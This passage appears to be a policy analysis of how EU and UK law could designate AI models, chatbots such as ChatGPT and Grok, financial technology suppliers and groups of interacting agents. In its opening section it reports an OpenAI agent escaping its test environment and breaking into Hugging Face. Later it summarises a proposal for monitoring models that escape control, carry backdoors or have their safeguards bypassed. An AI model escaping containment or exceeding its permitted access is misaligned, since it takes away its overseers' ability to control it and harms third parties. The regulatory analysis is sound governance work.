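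### The Hugging Face incident and models not yet on sale

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covered these incidents, because they happened during tests, before the models were on the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. He considered it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

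The Act's wording gives him considerable support. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply its agent to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense.

Bot Mutiny quotes a Commission official who offered a different interpretation. Under this interpretation, the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The comparison explains why the public has an interest in what happens in a laboratory, but it doesn't show that the legislators wrote a law to cover it.

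The guidelines contain better arguments for the Commission. The duty to notify can arise before training starts, so at least one duty can apply before a model is on the market. The duty to assess risks also starts early, when the pre-training run begins. Scannell could reply that these rules are written for a provider that intends to sell the model. They do not clearly cover a model that a laboratory plans to keep for itself.

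The broad definition of a model could be more useful to the Commission. If OpenAI made the version it was testing from the same large pre-training run as a model already on sale in the EU, the two would count as one model under the guidelines. OpenAI would then have owed duties for that model throughout, including while it tested the unreleased version. The argument would fail if the tested version came from a new run, but the AI Office can ask OpenAI how it was made.

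Under the guidelines, a firm also places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If A used an unreleased model to write and check the software behind its public chatbot, the model could be covered even though no customer had access to it. The case for coverage would be weaker if A were testing an unreleased model's hacking ability, since A would be studying the model and not relying on it to run a service.

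OpenAI may itself have thought that the Act applied. According to a headline linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the company notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Under the guidelines, providers must report serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. But a company might report an incident out of caution, or to have good relations with its regulator, without accepting that it had a legal duty to do so.

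The official's interpretation would also leave a gap before any harm occurs. If A tested an unreleased model and the model broke into a European bank, the Commission could start enforcing the Act after the break-in, but it could not have enforced a duty to contain the model during the test. California's SB 53 addresses this more directly because its duties cover a large developer's internal use of its own models. For the EU to do the same with confidence, either the Court of Justice would have to accept a broad reading of "placing on the market", or legislators would have to add internal testing to the Act.

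## Designating services and suppliers by how many depend on them, 2022 to 2026

The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face had no customers, and lawyers disagree about whether a law on products for sale applied to it. Two other EU laws, both adopted in late 2022, single out services and suppliers by how much others rely on them, so nobody has to measure what a model can do. The Digital Services Act (DSA) does this for online services that tens of millions of people use, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for technology suppliers that banks, insurers and other financial firms depend on. A mediocre chatbot with enough users could therefore qualify when the world's most capable model, if hardly anyone used it, would not.

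### How a service becomes "very large"

The DSA lets the European Commission designate a single service, either an online platform or a search engine, if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The Commission can base a designation on the users of one feature. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp because 51.7 million people used Channels, the app's feature for broadcasting to followers, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

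The Commission publishes the companies' figures without endorsing how they counted, so a firm near the threshold has some room to choose a counting method that suits it. A service can lose its designation if its audience shrinks. The Commission ended the designation of the video site Stripchat in May 2025, and the site's extra duties stopped four months later.

However, a popular service doesn't leave the category when a rival releases something better, which is partly why Hacker and colleagues prefer the DSA to the AI Act. The DSA also doesn't require a risk to affect the EU market, so harm to elections or children counts even if it has no effect on trade.

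But the number of monthly users is a crude measure of reliance. Someone who looks up one recipe counts as much as someone who asks about their medication every day, and the number doesn't reflect how easily either could switch to another service.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission brought three more services under the DSA's strictest duties: ChatGPT as a search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms. Until then, the search engine category included only Google Search, with 364 million declared EU users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users for ChatGPT, about three and a half times the threshold.

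According to PYMNTS, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company's published EU numbers, including that figure, count only people who use ChatGPT for search. OpenAI has not had to publish a comparable figure for people who only chat.

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people query more or less the whole web and may present the results "in any format". The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". The breadth of "any format" supports this classification, since ChatGPT writes an answer with links instead of the list Google traditionally showed.

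The Commission could have considered the platform category instead, which covers services that spread their users' content to the public. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that platform law usually protects a company from liability for what its users upload. Applying it to a chatbot would have implied that the model's answers were somebody else's content.

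Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is partly a platform anyway, because users can build custom versions of it for others to use. They acknowledge that the number of people using these versions is unknown. Without that number, a trigger based on user counts can't work for this feature.

The designation was slow. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024, and it averaged 120.4 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025. The additional duties apply from January 2027, about fifteen months after that period ended. ChatGPT was already subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines, but the delay supports Google's 2023 objection that user numbers become known only after release.

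### Does the designation cover the chat?

Politico described the designation as narrow, according to Stan. If a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, the answer should fall under the DSA, but a follow-up conversation about whom to vote for may not. OpenAI also referred specifically to search in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, saying that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA".

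Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are more open to the chat function being covered. They note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat function could be one. The precedents are mixed, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging.

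Lorente and Gardhouse go further, arguing that even a version of ChatGPT with no web access resembles a search engine because it answers the same questions from what it learned in training. Their comparison describes why people use it, but it stretches a definition that requires searches of websites. A model's parameters are not websites, and often nobody can trace an answer to a particular page.

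The way ChatGPT works strengthens the argument about related systems. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that users no longer have to choose a search mode, because ChatGPT determines when a question needs the live web. A conversation about voting could therefore move in and out of search several times without the user noticing. An auditor who examined only the searches would miss how ChatGPT used the results two messages later.

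A cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps, according to MLex. If they are two services, the chat function would need its own legal category as well as its own user count.

### What the designation adds to OpenAI's duties

From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks from ChatGPT's design, functioning and use. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists illegal content and negative effects on minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI must also undergo an independent audit every year, set up a separate compliance function, give vetted researchers access to data and publish a repository of its advertisements. The Commission can fine it up to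 6% of its global annual revenue, twice the maximum percentage for breaches of the AI Act's model rules.

These risks overlap with the ones OpenAI must assess for its most capable models, but the DSA is better suited to everyday harms. If ChatGPT's search answers encouraged teenagers to starve themselves, OpenAI could argue under the AI Act that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, since older chatbots give similar advice. That argument would be irrelevant under the DSA, which lists harm to minors as a risk regardless of how advanced the technology is.

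The DSA also gives outside researchers a right of access to data, which they can use to look for problems. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect researchers to study how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, a process that could affect the income and visibility of news publishers. The research group AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to news sites. The DSA's audits are less independent than they sound, because the designated company picks its own auditor.

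Some of the duties are a poor fit for chatbots. A designated service that recommends content must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling its users. On a video site, that could mean a list of popular videos. ChatGPT users can turn off its memory of earlier conversations, but within a single conversation they may still reveal their job, illnesses or politics, any of which can affect the next answer. Olaizola Rosenblat sees no clear way to apply the rule to ChatGPT.

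Advertising raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across 31 markets on August 24, a week before the designation. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations where their products might be relevant. The DSA requires a service to disclose how advertisers target "groups of recipients", and OpenAI could argue that the hints describe conversations instead of people. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to issue guidelines that close this gap, so that the public can see whether a company asked to advertise beside conversations about, for instance, a health symptom.

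Designating a service under the DSA could also weaken the AI Act's duties for the models inside it. Recital 118 of the adopted AI Act kept the presumption from the November 2023 draft that a model built into a designated service meets the corresponding model duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. OpenAI could try to rely on this for the models in ChatGPT, but the DSA's list of risks doesn't clearly include a model escaping its developer's control. The presumption also wouldn't help with models that OpenAI sells to other firms through its programming interface, because those firms' products are not part of ChatGPT.

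Hacker and colleagues think the presumption can work only if a provider examines how the model and the service change each other's risks. For Bing, Microsoft would have to consider both how often the model gives false answers and how those answers spread when millions of people see them above the search results. Separate reports on the model and the website could both omit this interaction.

### Grok on X

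The best example of a harm that spans the two laws involves Grok, a chatbot from xAI, which belongs to the same corporate group as the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many used it to make them appear undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that users generated and spread.

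X was already a designated platform, so the Commission did not have to show anything about Grok's training. On January 26, 2026, it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions. The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk report before deploying those functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

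Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. After studying the legal and technical links between X and Grok, she concludes that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave built-in chatbots out of their risk assessments. The decision could also affect ChatGPT, whose chat function raises a similar question about what counts as a related system.

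The AI Act's model rules would have been a weaker basis for action. Grok 3's training compute was more than ten times the EU's threshold, but xAI could have replied that older image generators pose the same risk. The Act's new ban on systems that make such images avoids that argument, but it came late. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records that the ban took effect on December 2, 2026, almost a year after the images spread across X.

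xAI could have reduced the harm by training Grok to refuse such requests or by filtering its output, and X could have reduced it by removing the feature or stopping people from posting the results. Because the two companies have the same owner, a duty on either puts pressure on both. If X had bought the chatbot from an unrelated supplier, a rule for X alone would have left X relying on its contract to get the model corrected.

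A chatbot's legal position depends on the service in which people use it. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if the chatbot had been part of a social network, as Grok is. This distinction makes sense for images that spread through a feed, but less sense for harm that occurs in a private conversation, where the surrounding service adds little.

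The Grok investigation was still undecided in early December 2026. The DSA sets no deadline for such investigations, and the Commission took 19 months to go from opening its case against the shopping site Temu to fining it €200 million. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions will help much if regulators can't enforce the existing law when the content is plainly illegal.

In a different case that is further along, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over its misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine at the EU's General Court, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support the company (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The court's judgment will not settle whether X should have assessed Grok.

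### Critical suppliers to finance

A count of users would be almost useless for the companies that supply banks. A cloud company may have only a few hundred banks as customers, and yet millions of people could lose access to their money if its servers failed. DORA therefore uses four broader criteria for designating a critical supplier:

- how a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number and size of the firms it serves
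- how important those firms are to the financial system
- how far they rely on the supplier for critical functions, directly or through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace the supplier or move to another one

Every financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, including the subcontractors that support its critical functions. The EU's three supervisory agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets combine these registers to find the suppliers on which many firms depend. A single bank could not identify them because it does not know what its competitors have bought.

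The agencies published their first list on November 18, 2025, naming 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and Accenture. The list included no company whose main business is training AI models. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to models through their cloud services, including models from other developers, so the list already covers some of the ways banks get AI.

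One of the three agencies leads the supervision of each designated supplier. It can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. It can impose daily penalties on a supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection, but its recommendations are not binding. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or stop using the service. This would be hard on the banks, since the supplier was designated because they would struggle to replace it.

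The UK's regime for "critical third parties" has a simpler test and stronger powers. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then make rules for the supplier and give it binding directions. Their rules took effect in January 2025.

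A year later, the Treasury had not designated any companies. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the delay and urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. A fault at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 had already shown the risk by interrupting online banking at Lloyds and other British banks.

| | Digital Services Act | DORA | UK critical third parties |
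|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | An online service | A technology supplier to finance | A supplier to finance |
| Trigger | A decision based on 45 million monthly EU users | A decision based on the effects of failure, customers' reliance and ease of replacement | A decision that disruption could threaten the financial system |
| Who decides | European Commission | Three EU supervisory agencies | UK Treasury |
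| Main powers | Investigations and fines of up to 6% of global revenue | Inspections and recommendations, with penalties for refusing to cooperate | Binding rules and directions |
| AI developers | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | No specialist developer on the first list | No designations by January 2026 |

Like the US designation of financial firms, both supplier regimes require officials to judge what would happen if a company failed. But they focus on the company's service rather than its finances, and the service could go offline even while the company is solvent and profitable.

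### How concentrated is the reliance on AI?

The case for designating AI suppliers depends on whether many firms rely on the same ones. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed nearly 120 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three quarters already used AI, and outside suppliers provided a third of the reported uses, up from 17% in 2022.

The three most commonly named cloud companies accounted for 73% of firms' mentions of cloud providers. The equivalent figures were 44% for model providers and 33% for data providers. The greater concentration in cloud computing helps explain why cloud companies are so prominent on the EU's list. Because the survey counted mentions, a supplier of a minor office tool could count as much as one whose model approves loans. The survey also predates the widespread use of agents, which may have made banks more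 dependent on particular models.

Counting suppliers can also understate how similar the models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. In one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match only a third of the time.

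Models from the same developer made especially similar mistakes, and so did larger and more accurate models from different developers. A bank that replaced one leading model with another might gain some protection against an outage but much less against mistakes that both models make.

The size of this effect in banking is unknown. Test questions offer a few fixed answers, while an agent that manages payments has many possible actions. The 60% figure also doesn't show how often two models are wrong at the same time. Suppose each of two agents wrongly treats a healthy bank as failing in 1% of cases. Both will make this mistake together in 0.01% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 1% if they always make the same errors. The rate for two different models is probably somewhere in between, and a regulator would need tests on real banking tasks to measure it.

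In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge risks in the same way. But sharing a model doesn't always make firms follow one another. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models play a trading game designed to study herding among people. They report that the models relied more on their own information than on other traders' actions and herded less than people had, although different instructions could make them herd. An integrator's instructions may therefore matter as much to a run on a bank as who trained the model.

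### Twenty jurisdictions and their existing regulators

The EU and UK regimes for suppliers put new duties under existing financial supervisors. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern in many places. They searched the laws, guidance, strategies and proposals of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, counting the EU as one, for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous behavior and reporting serious incidents.

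Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of provisions were in binding law. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Duties fell on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms, which the responsible institutions already regulated for other reasons. Four in five of the regulators and other bodies had mandates that predated general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models.

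This approach is quick because an existing regulator has staff, legal powers and a list of the firms it supervises. It also suits countries that can't easily inspect a laboratory in California or Beijing but can inspect a local bank. However, the duty may fall on a firm that did little to cause the risk. Schwab and colleagues give the example of a model that can make sexual images of children. The developer's choices about training data and safety tuning largely determine whether the model can do this, but people may make the images in any country where the model is available.

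The sample explains part of this result, because Schwab and colleagues deliberately left out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. Counting provisions also gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as a major duty. Even so, the pattern shows that the choice of unit can be accidental. If a country already has strict rules for banks and none for schools, a bank's chatbot may be scrutinized long before a similar one in a classroom.

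### Who falls outside the count

Designation by number of users most obviously misses capable models that few people use. Firm C could offer 500 customers a model that is excellent at finding security holes and stay far below any threshold based on user numbers. If a developer keeps its best model for internal use, that model has no outside users. For these dangers, a threshold on training compute applies earlier, even if it is inaccurate.

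User counts also miss people who depend on a model through a business that uses it. When a shop, a hospital and an insurer each send requests to the same model, the developer may see only three accounts, although the answers affect thousands of people. Spain's abandoned 2023 proposal would have partly dealt with this by counting business users. The DSA counts the users of platforms and search engines, and a programming interface for companies is normally neither.

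The DSA misses a third kind of reliance because it is spread over many products. Suppose ten firms each build a search chatbot on A's model, and each attracts 10 million EU users. The DSA would treat the chatbots as ten separate services, each well below the 45 million threshold, yet a fault in A's model could affect up to 100 million users at once. DORA deals with this better because its criteria include reliance through subcontractors, but it applies only to finance.

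### Firm B and the banks

Firm B's agent cannot meet the DSA's test. It is neither a search engine nor a platform, and its direct customers are 400 banks. Even if those banks serve 100 million people, none of those people counts as a user of B's agent under the DSA.

DORA fits B much better. If B runs the agent as a continuing service for banks in the EU, it is a technology supplier, and its revenue of $80 million doesn't exempt it. The agencies would look at how much money the 400 banks hold, whether the agent handles critical payments and how quickly the banks could replace it. They would see from the banks' registers that all 400 depend on B, which no single bank can see.

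A might also appear in the registers. If B's agent sends each request to A's servers, A is a subcontractor supporting a critical function, and the agencies could count every bank that reaches A, whether through B or another integrator. But if B runs its own copy of the model on rented servers, A may no longer supply a continuing service. The registers could then list the cloud company and omit A, whose model makes the decisions.

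Designation would help most if B's service failed. The lead agency could examine B's backups, its security and its plans for helping banks move to another supplier. In the run on a healthy bank, though, B's servers are working and each agent is doing what B sold it to do. DORA covers the resilience of technology, so B could argue that sensible withdrawals by its customers are not a technology risk. The UK's test has the same weakness, because it requires a failure or disruption in the supplier's services.

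A determined supervisor might answer that an agent that can empty a bank within hours is a risk to operations, whatever B calls it. It could recommend that B delay large withdrawals or alert somebody when many agents start acting alike. If B refused, the EU authorities' last resort would be to make the banks stop using the agent. If all 400 had to return to manual payments on the same morning, payments would almost certainly be delayed, and any agents still running elsewhere could respond to the delays by withdrawing money.

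## Proposals for groups of models, tools and users, 2025 to 2026

A supervisor who stops B's service acts on only one supplier, but the run on the healthy bank comes from 400 agents reacting to one another. Each agent passes its own tests, and the loss appears only when the agents interact. This may be a reason to designate the whole group as a composite system.

But that group has no owner, directors or bank account, so it can't receive an order or pay a fine. A law could still use the group to trigger duties, for example once agents at 50 or more banks can move money among themselves without human approval. Those duties could also cover the group's joint behavior. They would have to fall on somebody else, as under Title VIII, where designating an activity puts duties on the institutions that carry it out. Much of the recent work on interacting agents bears on who should have those duties.

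### What tests of single agents leave out

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They sort the failures that can result by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, such as in setting prices. The bank run is a conflict because each agent protects its own bank's money and all the banks may end up worse off.

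Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how much more tests of a group can reveal than tests of its members. They first asked three language models, 324 times each, what to do with a holding of 300 shares. The prompts included recent prices, whether the holding had lost money and, in some cases, an alarming headline. A DeepSeek model sold in 89% of cases when there was no headline, the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and the holding was already losing money, which is a defensible choice for a single investor.

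They then simulated an hour of trading in one stock priced at $100, with up to 800 agents that bought and sold as often as the models had. A large seller with no connection to the agents sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes. Without agents, the price fell by 2.6%. With 200 agents that behaved like the DeepSeek model, it fell by at least 5% in 32% of runs, and with 300 agents it did so in 94%. Agents based on an OpenAI model made no difference, because that model never traded on price changes alone.

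Testing the DeepSeek model alone would show that it sells when prices fall, but not how many such agents the market could bear. That number depends on how easily the market absorbs sales, which the model's developer does not control. It is also uncertain, because the simulated market was thin, and when Wang and Saxena allowed for the small number of answers used to estimate each probability, the 94% became a range from 40% to 100%. The result still shows why it is hard to choose who should bear the duty, because if the 300 investors were spread evenly over three brokers, each broker would see 100 customers making ordinary sales.

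Similar agents do not always cause problems. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes another simulated market, in which prices stayed closer to the share's true value as language models replaced traders who acted at random. A legislator therefore shouldn't treat a group as dangerous merely because its members share a model or make correlated errors. All of this evidence comes from simulations, and the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found no study that had recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

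*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), written by employees of the Spanish bank Santander, reports a third simulation, in which 200 agents inside one lender approve or reject loans. Two groups of applicants were equally creditworthy, but one had shorter credit records, so the agents' estimates for that group were less certain. Each agent had to give the same decision to any two applicants with the same cautious score, and always did. But the agents marked applicants down for uncertainty, increasingly so as the simulation went on, and the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points.

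This example is weaker evidence for a composite unit than it first appears, because comparing approval rates at a single agent would probably have revealed the gap too. The main fault was a badly chosen test. The paper's proposals about responsibility are more useful. It uses the term "accountability non-compositionality" for cases in which nobody can explain or answer for a joint outcome, even though every part has an owner. A single bank can address this by keeping a register of its agents and a map of how they depend on one another. It can make business units responsible for the agents and customer outcomes, have the risk department oversee interventions, and leave the board accountable for the whole, but 400 separate banks have no common board to take that role.

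### Mehta's two-layer system

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a public body to monitor AI risks across firms. In finance, macro-prudential rules address dangers that build up across many firms, while micro-prudential rules are meant to keep each firm sound. Mehta argues that AI policy has so far developed mostly micro-prudential rules. The proposal borrows from Basel III, the international bank standards that followed the 2008 crisis, and would cover the AI that developers use internally first and products for customers later.

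The first layer would collect warnings from developers' own testers, outside testers, independent researchers and government evaluators about dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches and hidden flaws such as backdoors. A government coordinator would sort the warnings by severity and send them to one of four working groups, on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would have a plan ready, which might include cutting a model off from a network. In the United States, Mehta suggests that the export-control agency receive the warnings and the government's AI testing center assess them. Neither can currently compel anyone to report, so the system would start as a voluntary pilot.

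The second layer gives each model three scores, which determine how strict its safeguards must be. The main one, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely used system so far. Mehta works through an imaginary research agent trained with 3×10^26 FLOP:

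| Indicator | What it measures | Example | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | Possible extent of the damage | 6.4×10^25 | Strictest tier starts at 5×10^25 |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | Expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Alignment Robustness Score | How consistently the model behaves safely under pressure | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

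Because the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, the calculation uses the top of the plausible ranges for autonomy and reach, 0.85 and 0.25. The best estimates, 0.70 and 0.15, would give a score of only 3.15×10^25. A developer that hides information therefore gets a worse score. The developer's own staff did 1,200 of the 1,680 hours of testing, and those hours are weighted at only 30%. The developer would have to isolate the agent from most of the network, stop it from writing to software that other systems use, halt any expansion and accept an independent evaluation.

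Mehta would also create a tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" for frontier developers and major suppliers of computing power whose failure or compromise could harm the whole AI ecosystem. A firm could qualify because of its capabilities, its share of computing power or how many others depend on it. Its duties would grow with the size of the whole firm rather than depend on any single model. Small projects would face little paperwork.

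A further indicator, the Capability Surge Index, would track growth in these institutions' combined compute-at-risk, along with results on dangerous-capability tests and agent benchmarks. When the index rose quickly, the coordinator would have to respond publicly, but it could decide how far to tighten the safeguards. The coordinator would also monitor links between developers, including shared training data, cloud companies, software tools and staff who move between firms. One warning sign would be the same method of bypassing safeguards working on two developers' models within one reporting period.

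The proposal designates firms and leaves the composite system to the coordinator. A would probably be in the top tier, but B and the banks would not. The compute-at-risk formula could partly reflect the 400 banks, since they increase the reach of A's model. But a sum of scores for single models doesn't measure how those models react to one another, and a run depends on those reactions. Only the monitoring of links addresses them, and Mehta concedes that the necessary measurements don't yet exist. Banking regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure such connections.

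### Gaps between the EU's roles

The EU's AI Act already divides duties among the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this division assumes that a system has a clear boundary when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each risk can be matched to one of these roles. An agent's risks change whenever its user gives it a new tool or permission, but its legal category may stay the same.

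They find that agents widen the knowledge gap Reed and colleagues described between developers and integrators. The 2026 amendments help with one case. When a bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, for example by having B's agent judge loan applications, B must now give it technical documents and access for testing. B can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that customers must not adapt the agent that way. Even where the duty applies, it covers only what B must give that bank and doesn't require the banks to share information with each other.

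The rules on serious incidents have a similar weakness. Providers must report an incident once someone can establish a causal link to their system or model. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this link is hard to establish when a model, outside tools and several firms' systems cause the harm together and the evidence is spread among those firms. After the run, perhaps nobody would have to file a report, because A could say that its model made no mistake, B that its agent worked as sold, and each bank that it only withdrew its own money.

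One proposal is to look beyond the model or system to the tools, permissions and interfaces around an agent, and to the contract, tort and financial law that already governs them. A legislator who followed it would turn to payment operators and banking supervisors, who have long experience of bank runs.

### Tracing a model's judgment to the people behind it

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) looks for responsibility among the people who shaped the model before anyone deployed it. Singhal draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who described a speed bump as an engineer's instruction that keeps working after the engineer has left. Singhal argues that, through training, a model similarly carries the judgment of the people who produced its data, those who ranked its answers, those who wrote its guiding principles, and those who set the thresholds for its safeguards. On this view, a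 model that "goes rogue" has broken a limit set by people who had not anticipated the circumstances.

Singhal therefore wants incident reports to state who decided, as well as what the model did. A developer that keeps its training secret would have to prove that its model did not cause a reported harm. A developer that registers its methods with a public authority would instead have to meet a recognized standard. Singhal addresses the objection that developers' safety frameworks already assess risks in use and assign responsibility within the firm. Singhal replies that the developer still chooses the risks, sets the limits and judges its own safeguards, so the firm under examination decides what society should tolerate.

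That reply is a strong argument for outside scrutiny of A, but it doesn't justify designating everyone in the chain. Millions of people may have written text in the training data, and they cannot change the model now. Singhal accepts this in principle, adding that people should answer "according to their knowledge, authority, and ability to intervene." Of the four groups, the developer would be mostly responsible under that test, because it chose the data, instructed the people who ranked the answers and can retrain the model.

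Tracing also explains only part of the run. It could show that A had rewarded cautious answers about money, which affected all 400 agents at once, but not why caution was harmless at 50 banks and disastrous at 400. That depends on how many banks bought the agent and what they connected it to.

### Five possible addressees

Whoever bears the duties for a composite system faces three difficulties, one of which is drawing the system's boundary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds little practical guidance on bounding systems built from several suppliers' parts, and no standard way to list the dependencies or say who is responsible where the parts meet. A list of dependencies can also go out of date quickly, for example when a bank connects its agent to a new payment network the day after the list is made.

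Another problem is proving who contributed what. Suppose three agents withdraw money first and 397 follow. The first three started the run, but the others did most of the damage, and none of it would have happened if the healthy bank's agent had not delayed a payment. Finally, whoever holds the duty needs the power to act during the run.

| Possible addressee | Boundary | Proof of contribution | Power to act |
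|---|---|---|---|
| Operator that coordinates the agents | Its own customers | Good, if it keeps records | Strong while it runs the agents itself |
| Owner of a shared marketplace or protocol | Everyone who connects | Records what agents did, but not why | Strong in a marketplace, weak for an open protocol |
| Cloud host | Its own customers | Often cannot see the content | Can cut off computing power |
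| Public monitor | Can change as the system does | Depends on what firms must report | Depends on its legal powers |
| Several firms jointly | A list of firms that soon dates | Need not be settled before victims are paid | Each controls only its own part |

B, the operator, is the best candidate for the duty if it runs all 400 agents on its own servers. It knows which banks are connected, can see when many agents start withdrawing money, and can slow them all down with one update. It could do for the group what Santander's researchers want a bank to do for its own agents. But if 250 banks bought their agents from B and 150 from a competitor, neither firm would see all the withdrawals. B would also lose most of its control if the banks ran their own copies.

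If the agents deal with each other through a common marketplace or protocol, its owner is in much the same position as a clearing house. It sees every transaction and can refuse or delay one, whichever firm supplied the agent. Hammond and colleagues describe tools such an owner could use, including identity numbers for agents and ways to undo an agent's actions. They also mention the automatic halts that stock exchanges use when prices move too fast. The owner would not know why an agent had withdrawn money, but could still slow withdrawals down.

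Unlike a marketplace, a protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and anyone may be able to use it without permission from whoever wrote it. The people who write an open protocol for agents could not stop a withdrawal, just as those who wrote the email standards can't stop a fraudulent message. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to supply protocols, which make agents more useful, but to invest too little in monitoring and incident reporting. In the invented case, the withdrawals must still pass through some payment system, whose operator may already have a supervisor.

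**The cloud host.** Goemans and colleagues say a cloud company could check who its customers are, scan some of their activity for signs of misuse, and look for unusual patterns of computation. None of these measures would reveal the run, because the customers are well-known banks doing nothing illegal, and deciding to withdraw money takes an ordinary amount of computing. Banks also want their data kept confidential, even from the host. A duty on the host is more plausible for a hacking operation that needs an exceptional amount of inference, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that even this activity would stand out.

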